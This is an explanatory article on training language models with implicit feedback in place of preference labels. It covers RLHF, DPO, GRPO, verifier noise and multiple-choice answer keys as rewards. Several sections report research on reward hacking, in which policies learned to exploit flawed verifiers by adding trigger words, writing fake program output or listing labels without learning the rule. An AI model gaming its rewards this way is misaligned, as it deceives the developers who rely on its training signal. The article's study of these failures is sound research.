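# Reinforcement learning from implicit feedback: training language models without a preference dataset

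## What is preference training, and what would it mean to do without a preference dataset?

In preference training, people or other models compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like it. The prompts, responses and marks form a preference dataset. Several research groups have tried to get the same effect from material made for another purpose, such as exam answer keys or records of what users did with a chatbot's replies. "Implicit feedback" is a loose name for these signals, and "reinforcement learning from implicit feedback" is a loose name for training on them.

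### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the policy

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, replied with two sentences saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his terms.

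Some of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, where developers continue next-token training on a smaller set of prompts with good responses. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. But it trains the model to predict one given response token by token, with no examples of what to avoid, while preference training works on whole responses and includes bad ones.

The model can be seen as a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Training changes those probabilities.

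### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a fine-tuned policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure before proposing a shortcut through it. Developers sample two responses to each prompt and show them to a human labeler, who picks one. Labelers do not always pick the same way, so the procedure needs an account of how picks arise, and a popular choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

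$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference counts: add ten points to every response to a prompt and no predicted choice changes. Comparisons therefore show how a response stands against others to the same prompt, and leave its absolute quality open.

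Developers then train a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. They fit it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler chose and y_l is the one the labeler rejected. The fitted reward model can score responses that no human has read.

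The last step trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text used to fit it. A policy that drifts far enough can produce high-scoring responses that read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

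### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. For any reward function, the objective above has a known best policy: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each response by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues read this relation backwards. Every policy then corresponds to a reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the policy itself can take the reward model's place in the fitting step:

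$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO makes the chosen response more probable than it was under the starting model, makes the rejected response less probable, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training needs no fresh samples from the policy, which saves a lot of computation. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe, compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and the DPO run about 4 hours on one, with similar average scores.

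In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity β log(π/π_ref) an "implicit reward", but the term is unrelated to implicit feedback. DPO still needs preference labels, even though it does not train a separate reward model.

### Reinforcement with a group baseline

DPO needs pairs of responses, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO need only a score for each response. Most proposals for replacing preference labels use policy-gradient methods for that reason. The policy generates a response, some procedure scores it, and a parameter update makes the response more probable if the score was good and less probable if it was bad.

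Good compared with what? As Lambert explains, raw scores make for very noisy updates, and subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the direction of the update on average. PPO trains an additional network to predict the baseline. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments, and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. Response i then has the advantage

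$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The correct responses are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Each response's advantage weights the update for every token in that response. Some versions skip the division because it adds weight to questions on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

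Adding a constant to all eight rewards would change nothing, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so the question contributes no signal.

Shao and colleagues scored responses with a learned reward model, but the update doesn't require one. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert's group introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using PPO. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the response. A correct response received a fixed reward (10 in their runs), and any other response received zero. Their roughly 30,000 prompts were either mathematics problems with recorded answers or instructions with constraints that a program can check. Unit tests can serve as the verifier for code, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes.

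### What counts as having no preference dataset

A method does without an explicit preference dataset when none of its training signal comes from a label that a person or a model gave as a judgement of which response is better. This definition depends on why the label exists, not on the format of the data. Pairs of correct and incorrect answers look just like preference data, and DPO will run on them, but if an answer key sorted the pairs, nobody compared the responses. Lambert describes pairs of this sort for mathematics. Using an existing reward model does not qualify, because it was trained on someone else's preference labels.

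The test for training without preference data can apply to a single stage or to the model's whole training history. *Tulu 3* meets only the looser, single-stage standard. Its RLVR stage uses no preference labels, but it starts from models already trained with DPO, on more than 270,000 preference examples for the smaller model, and it initializes PPO's baseline network from a reward model. The stricter standard requires the starting model to be free of preference labels too. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to this, because its main experiments start from pretrained base models. An experiment that meets only the looser standard can show that a signal adds something after preference training, but not that the signal would have been enough alone.

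Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model does the labeling, does not do without a preference dataset on either reading. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the same notation for human and model annotators, because both supply a one or a zero for whether the first response beats the second. The human contribution can shrink to a written rubric, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, but the labeling model still has to judge which response is better. *Tulu 3* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label its preference data. When the team tried five judge models on the same 10,000 prompts and responses, the policies trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across benchmarks. So RLAIF is a cheaper way to get a preference dataset, and the choice of judge seems to matter little, at least among strong models.

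### Where the information comes from

The candidate substitutes fall into four groups according to the source of their information.

| Source | How it becomes a reward | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A verifier compares the response with the recorded answer | The people who wrote the questions and settled the answers |
| Reference text | A model's probability for the reference answer supplies the score | The author of the reference answer |
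| A model's probabilities | The score comes from a pretrained or fine-tuned model's probabilities for the response, or from the policy's own confidence or the agreement among its samples | The writers of the training text, and whoever picked the prompts |
| User behaviour | Developers infer approval from replies, edits, copies or clicks | The users, who were busy with something else |

Every cell in the third column is filled. Zhao and colleagues point out that RLVR needs experts to annotate solutions in mathematics and thorough test suites in programming. An answer key still depends on human judgement. Someone decides the correct answer once, in advance, and a program can then apply that decision to any number of responses. The decision covers only correctness, so the key to a medical exam cannot be used to judge whether an explanation is clear or would frighten a patient for no reason.

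User behaviour is the most varied of the four. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues used signals such as the length and sentiment of people's replies to a deployed chatbot. *Coactive Learning for Training Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* treats an improved version of the model's answer as preferable to the original, even when the improvement is small. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, because the user gives a rating on request. Implicit signals such as copies and clicks have their own biases.

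### The name

No single paper founded a method called reinforcement learning from implicit feedback. The exact phrase appears in *DPO RL with Implicit Feedback* (2024), a student project at New York University that ran DPO on pairs built from multiple-choice medical questions. The students hoped to lower costs, speed up development and remove annotators' biases. Their project is evidence of how people use the phrase, but it gives little reason to treat the phrase as the name of a method.

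They shortened reinforcement learning from implicit feedback to RLIF, an abbreviation that other papers use for different things. Zhao and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning from *internal* feedback, where the reward comes from the model itself; in their case, the reward is a measure of the policy's confidence in its own output. Later work such as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) follows them. Internal feedback belongs to the third row of the table and is one of several kinds of implicit feedback. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes these methods as replacements for the external reward in an existing algorithm such as GRPO, so they are less of an algorithm than the name suggests. *RLIF* (2023) uses the abbreviation for reinforcement learning via *intervention* feedback, where the reward signal is a human's decision to step in and correct a system.

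"Implicit feedback" has an older meaning in recommender systems, where it refers to behaviour, such as dwell time and engagement, that developers use to infer what users like without asking them. Li, Zhao and Zhou (2025) use the term in this sense for recommenders built on language models, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it for clicks, copies and skips used to train reward models.

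### Why avoid preference labels at all

The most obvious reason to do without a preference dataset is cost. Lambert says human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, with a smaller contract at about $500,000. A typical contract might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the data from early batches than from later ones. Labels also work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a dataset bought for one model is less useful for the next. For these reasons, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI labels or existing reward models instead.

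Annotators also disagree, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe as a continuing problem for collecting feedback, whether the labels come from people or language models. They see a deeper problem in the reward model, which combines many crowdworkers' choices into one score and leaves it unclear whose values the policy reflects. People's preferences also change over time, but the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward.

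Annotators also share biases. Lambert lists tendencies to judge a response by its opening words, to prefer length and certain formatting, and to favour responses that flatter readers or agree with their stated beliefs, which is called sycophancy. Collecting more labels from the same people will not average these biases out, and a policy trained on the labels can pick them up. Flattery does not raise the score from a verifier that checks only the final number in a calculation.

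Lambert nonetheless considers preference data very hard to replace, with good reason. For both people and models, telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a good answer. The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so a labeler can rank two failed proofs, or two correct explanations when one is easier to follow. A verifier gives both proofs zero and both explanations full marks, and with a group baseline, equal rewards within a group produce no update.

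## What must a signal satisfy to take the place of preference labels?

A signal must meet six conditions to replace preference labels. It must rank better responses above worse ones more often than the reverse. It must vary among the responses the policy samples, and some of those responses must be good. Its errors must not follow a pattern the policy can learn. It must measure the quality the developer wants, and it must stay informative as training changes the policy. Some of these conditions come from theorems and others from failed training runs. Preference labels can also fail to meet most of them.

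### Better responses must score higher on average

The simplest case is a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of correct responses and a share *b* of incorrect ones. The difference J = a − b is the Youden index, which statisticians use to rate diagnostic tests. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts responses at random, or accepts all of them, has J = 0.

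Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are correct. The mean reward is then

$$pa + (1-p)b = b + pJ$$

In a large group, this mean is the baseline. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

$$\text{correct: } a - (b + pJ) = (1-p)J \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect: } b - (b + pJ) = -pJ$$

Training makes correct responses more probable and incorrect ones less probable when J is positive, and does the opposite when J is negative. When J is 0, training on average shifts probability in neither direction.

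Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones, so J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The mean reward is 0.41, which gives correct responses an expected advantage of 0.49 and incorrect ones −0.21. With a perfect verifier, these would be 0.70 and −0.30, so the verifier's errors shrink both advantages to 70% of their size without changing their signs. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, rescales the advantages but also preserves their signs.

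Accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a verifier's signal is. If only 10% of responses are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the role of J for GRPO and tested it on Python problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems, and they randomly corrupted the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates. One of their settings has the same error rates as the worked example.

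| J | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Problems solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The drop between the last two rows is large, considering how similar the two verifiers are. The two rows at J = 0.3 also differ, which suggests that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

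The "rate or fate" of the title refers to a stronger prediction that, as long as J is positive, noise slows training but does not change where it ends up. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, the same equations lead to a balance point that depends on J, and a noisier verifier leaves the policy permanently less accurate.

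The sign of J does not explain every result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. In another, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still dispute whether the cause is a clipping rule in the update that amplifies behaviors the model already had, benchmark questions in the model's pretraining data, or the strength of the model. Whatever the cause, a rise in accuracy alone does not show that a reward was informative.

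### The same condition for pairs

Label errors in pairs work in much the same way. Suppose a careful judge would prefer response A to response B with probability P, and something flips the recorded label with probability ε. The chance that the label favours A is (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), which rearranges to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For any constant ε below one half, the labels favour A whenever the true preferences do. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, they favour A 74% of the time. The factor 1 − 2ε plays the same role as J does for a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that divides by this factor to undo the shrinkage, and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. At ε = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels contain no information about the true preferences.

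Noise can still harm training even when it preserves the order. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset worsened every method it compared, including DPO variants designed to withstand noise. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels had, by construction, a 50% win rate against the reference. With the highest share of flipped labels, the rate was 34.5%.

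An average flip rate below one half may not be enough when the chance of a flip depends on some feature of the responses. Suppose the better response is the longer one in half of all pairs, and labelers get 10% of those pairs wrong but 70% of the pairs where the better response is shorter. The average flip rate is 40%, so the labels favour the better response in 60% of pairs, but they favour the longer response in 80%. A model fitted to these labels will learn more about length than about quality, and more labels of the same kind will only make its predictions more confident. Correcting for a constant 40% flip rate would rescale the labels but would not fix the reversed preference in pairs where the shorter response is better.

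*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared constant and feature-dependent label flips on simulated robot tasks. Some kinds of feature-dependent noise badly hurt a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, which was built to catch random errors. In most settings, a method with no filter did better. These are control tasks, so the result is only suggestive for language models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each pair of language-model responses, ignoring pairs near 50% and reversing the labels of those above it. That could repair the length example, but only with a source of good estimates.

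### The signal must vary among the policy's responses

A verifier can be right about every response and still teach nothing, if it gives them all the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a general result about reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

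The right-hand side measures how far apart the rewards of two independent responses from the policy tend to be. Ranking accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so a reward can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance if the policy's likely responses all score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance at the start. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

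The main experiment used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth and tested two kinds of substitute. One was the same model with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order, which cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The others were five ordinary reward models trained to imitate the ground truth, and these ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The squeezed version made no ranking errors, yet it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model much more slowly than the less accurate imitation models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imitation model even beat training on the ground truth.

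Accuracy mattered later in training. When training on a proxy reward ran long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one pass, an average of variance and accuracy best predicted the improvement in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

The variance of the reward depends on both the reward function and the policy. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models was most useful depended on the language model. If the reward is binary and the verifier accepts a share q of the responses to a question, the variance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. Even a flawless answer key to a primary-school arithmetic test is therefore useless for training a strong model, because every response is correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences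 between rewards, including accidental ones.

### The policy must sometimes sample good responses

Other questions are so hard that the policy almost never gets them right. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight samples contains no correct response 92% of the time. Even a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains none 53% of the time. If the probability is exactly zero, training never starts. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a kind of solution that starts at zero probability stays there.

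Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Mind the Gap* that when a model selects among its own outputs, the samples must differ in quality. If the model always picks the most likely next token, every sample is identical and there is nothing to select.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, put a number on it. They study training that concentrates a model's probability on the response y\*(x) that the starting model already rates as most probable, a process they call sharpening. Their coverage coefficient is

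$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where π_base is the starting model. In the worst case, any method that only samples from this model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coefficient. Because the formula averages reciprocals, hard prompts dominate it. If y\* has probability 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/10,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 5,001. Methods that deliberately explore unusual responses can get around the limit when the problem has enough structure.

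The result concerns the response the model itself ranks highest, which need not be a good one. But Razin and colleagues show that, with a suitable reward, the same reciprocal bounds how long a simplified policy takes to improve. The time is at most proportional to 1/π(y | x), where y is some sufficiently good response.

Preference labels can improve a policy that has never succeeded at a task, because a labeler can rank its failed attempts. The chosen response in a DPO pair can also come from another model or a person. A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong neither ranks failed attempts nor supplies better responses, so an answer key is a bad choice for a weak model facing very hard problems.

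### The errors must not follow a pattern the policy can learn

The calculation with J assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any incorrect response. Real verifiers accept some incorrect responses more readily than others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors, which depend only on whether the response is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on other features of the question or the response. A policy can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones.

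Two models were trained to add and subtract decimal numbers, starting from a success rate of about 20%, using a verifier that was perfect except for planted errors. The table gives their accuracy on new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
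| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound working. Nearly every response then earned full reward, so the variance in reward vanished and learning stalled. When the word was "python", the models wrote what looked like a program, then made up its output.

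J does not predict the collapse. The planted errors only added acceptances, so the verifier still accepted every correct answer, and J could not fall below zero at any point in training. J fails here because it counts all incorrect responses alike. At the start, the policy was right about one time in five when it worked by hand, so that style earned an average reward of 0.2, while the Python style always earned 1. Updates therefore favoured the Python style, including the wrong answers that came with it.

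A low error rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee a good result either. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models performed worse. In the case of trigger phrases, the damage was predicted by how often the phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it tended to be right or wrong. Common phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones mostly disappeared.

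Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo produced repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models eventually learned the arithmetic, but they learned it late.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors like the "python" one that nobody planted. It looks at the tests that come with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and they consistently accept certain wrong programs. Zhang registered the main hypotheses in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways that differed only in the reward, which was either the original tests or a replacement set of about 105 tests per problem.

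The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang's audit confirmed bugs in nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter replacement tests. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the original tests was only 0.20 points behind the one trained with the stricter tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

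The two studies are consistent if the effect of a reward error depends on whether the same exploit works across problems. The word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic question, so one habit was enough. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a particular bug that doesn't help on the next problem. This is an inference from the two designs, and Zhang's evidence covers only short runs on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might find a trick that works across many weak test suites.

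The survey by Gupta and Joshi, which covers work up to September 2026, similarly argues that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It also reports cases in which nobody planted the error. One language-model judge tended to accept the opening phrases of an argument, and a policy trained against it ended up producing only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err the other way, by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Wrongly rejecting an answer usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, which gives answer keys an advantage over judges.

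However, 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. There is also no theory of exploitable errors like the one for random errors. For now, developers have to look at a verifier's actual mistakes to know whether it is safe to train against. Zhang offers a first check that takes little compute. Testing sixteen sampled solutions per problem against the stricter tests before training predicted quite well where the wrong rewards would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

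### The signal must measure the quality that is wanted

The value of J depends on the target. A verifier that compares final answers can have J = 1 for correctness and J = 0 for clarity, if clear and muddled solutions are equally likely to reach the right answer. If the developer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through a faulty step is an error, as Gupta and Joshi point out, even though the verifier works as designed. A multiple-choice key likewise gives a lucky guess the same credit as a worked solution.

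Their survey gives an example from logic puzzles. The task was to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the policy labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Formal proof has the same weakness. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

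A more accurate verifier does not help when the target is wrong. In one study in the survey, a judge rewarded responses for meeting a rubric, a written list of criteria. Even when a strong judge applied the rubric, the policy got better at meeting it, but other judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

Preference labels have this problem too, since labelers reward length and flattery. But a labeler reads the whole response and can react to anything in it, including faults that nobody thought to list. User behaviour covers more than an answer key does, but it comes only from the users who chose to react, and they may want something different from what other users want.

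### The signal must stay informative as the policy changes

Every quantity so far, including J, reward variance and coverage, is an average over the responses that the policy currently produces. Training changes those responses, so a verifier tested only on the starting model's outputs has been tested on text that the policy will soon stop producing.

A verifier can quickly become less reliable during training even if its rule stays the same. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500, because the policy had shifted toward wrong answers that the rule accepted.

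Verifiers can also get worse because the mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model checking answers without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study involved no reinforcement learning, so it is indirect evidence about training. In a study that did train a policy, using a weak judge to apply medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Rewards that a model generates for itself are especially vulnerable, because no independent standard stays fixed as the policy changes.

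A recorded answer is more stable, since the correct option on an exam doesn't change during training. But as the policy learns to answer the questions correctly, its rewards stop varying, and harder questions are needed. Preference datasets also become outdated, because their labels describe responses that the policy no longer gives.

Occasional access to a trustworthy verifier can partly make up for a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stalled, though the "python" runs needed it at every second step to avoid collapse. Even then, in most cases the policy kept the habit that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct answers.

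## Can multiple-choice answer keys serve as the reward?

Multiple-choice questions exist for almost every subject and a program can mark them, so their answer keys are an obvious way to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code. The policy reads a question and its options, writes its reasoning and ends with a letter. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the key and 0 otherwise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained a model on American medical licensing questions. In one, a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, and the model must pick the best treatment from five antibiotics and "none of the above". The answer key gives E, nitrofurantoin. The model gets a reward of 1 for choosing E, whether it worked out which drugs treat the infection and are safe in pregnancy, misread the symptoms, or guessed.

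### Right choices reached by wrong reasoning

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call credit of this kind a spurious reward. They model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends on the right option as

$$\Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight goes to s, also between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the model favours the right option despite its flawed reasoning. s is high when the distractors are absurd, because the model can reach the right option by elimination, and low when they match common misconceptions, because flawed reasoning then tends to end on one of them.

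With λ = 0.5, four options with strong distractors (s = 0.2) give 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5/4 = 0.225, and four options with weak distractors (s = 0.7) give 0.475. Adding six more weak distractors lowers the second value only to 0.40, and no number of them could bring it below 0.35. Better distractors therefore help more than additional ones in this example, but the ranking depends on λ. If random guessing had a weight above about 0.77, going from four options to ten would help more.

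For a developer who wants valid reasoning, this probability is the false acceptance rate in the Youden index. It applies only to responses with flawed reasoning, so a policy that usually reasons well receives few spurious rewards regardless of the answer options.

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly. A language model judged the reasoning in sampled responses, and people checked its judgments. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject benchmark, the rate of spurious rewards fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. On medical questions, stronger distractors reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%. The MMLU-Pro comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of options, because a question with all nine of its distractors also contains the strongest ones.

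### Training and testing with different numbers of options

To study the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by randomly removing wrong answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, two open models already tuned to follow instructions, on each version of about 8,000 questions, and tested every resulting model on every version of the remaining 1,413.

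Accuracy depended more on whether the training and test questions had similar numbers of options than on how many options the training questions had, so adding options in training did not reliably give a better model. Llama trained on two options scored 80.3% on two-option questions and 52.4% on ten-option ones. Trained on ten options, it scored 77.0% and 58.6%. Qwen showed the same trade-off. When it was trained on ten options instead of two, its accuracy fell 9 points on two-option questions and rose 3 points on ten-option ones. Qwen's best scores usually came when the training and test numbers were close, though not always when they were equal.

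A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, did no better. Two-option training raised its score on two-option questions from 81.9% to 86.1%, but raised its score on ten-option questions only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Ten-option training raised its ten-option score to 67.9%.

Part of the explanation is that two-option training apparently taught the smaller models something about where answers appear, along with whatever they learned about the subjects. When the researchers spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J, these models chose A and B too often. Training on a mixture of two to ten options did nearly as well on average as training on the best single number of options, so it is a sensible default when the developer does not know the format of later questions.

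### Weak and strong distractors

Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers from a model and estimated each distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. They then reduced each training question to the correct option and one distractor. The table shows accuracy on ten-option questions after training. In the fourth row, the model being trained wrote eight extra distractors for each two-option question.

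| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Two options expanded to ten by the model | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Ten original options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Compared with random distractors, weak ones lowered scores by 3 points for Llama and almost 7 for Qwen. Using the strongest distractor instead of a random one raised scores by less than a point. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a different and much larger model, picked the strongest distractors, both policies did slightly worse than with random ones. These results suggest that a question needs at least one distractor that the policy sometimes picks over the correct answer, but they give only weak evidence that the strongest distractor is best.

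With the weakest distractors, the policies soon answered many questions correctly in every sample, so those questions no longer provided a training signal. Responses also became shorter, which is consistent with the policies no longer needing to reason.

Exam questions often have weak distractors, so Guo and colleagues replace them using a procedure they call iterative distractor curation. It starts by discarding distractors that the model being trained never chooses. Another language model writes candidates to fill the gaps, and the procedure keeps those that attract some wrong answers. Once the gaps are filled, it repeatedly tries to replace the weakest distractor with a stronger one. A separate check rejects candidates that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" where the key gives "vitamin B1". This check rejected at least one candidate for 4.4% of questions. Seven rounds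 took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

They applied the method to MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and averaged the results over five medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
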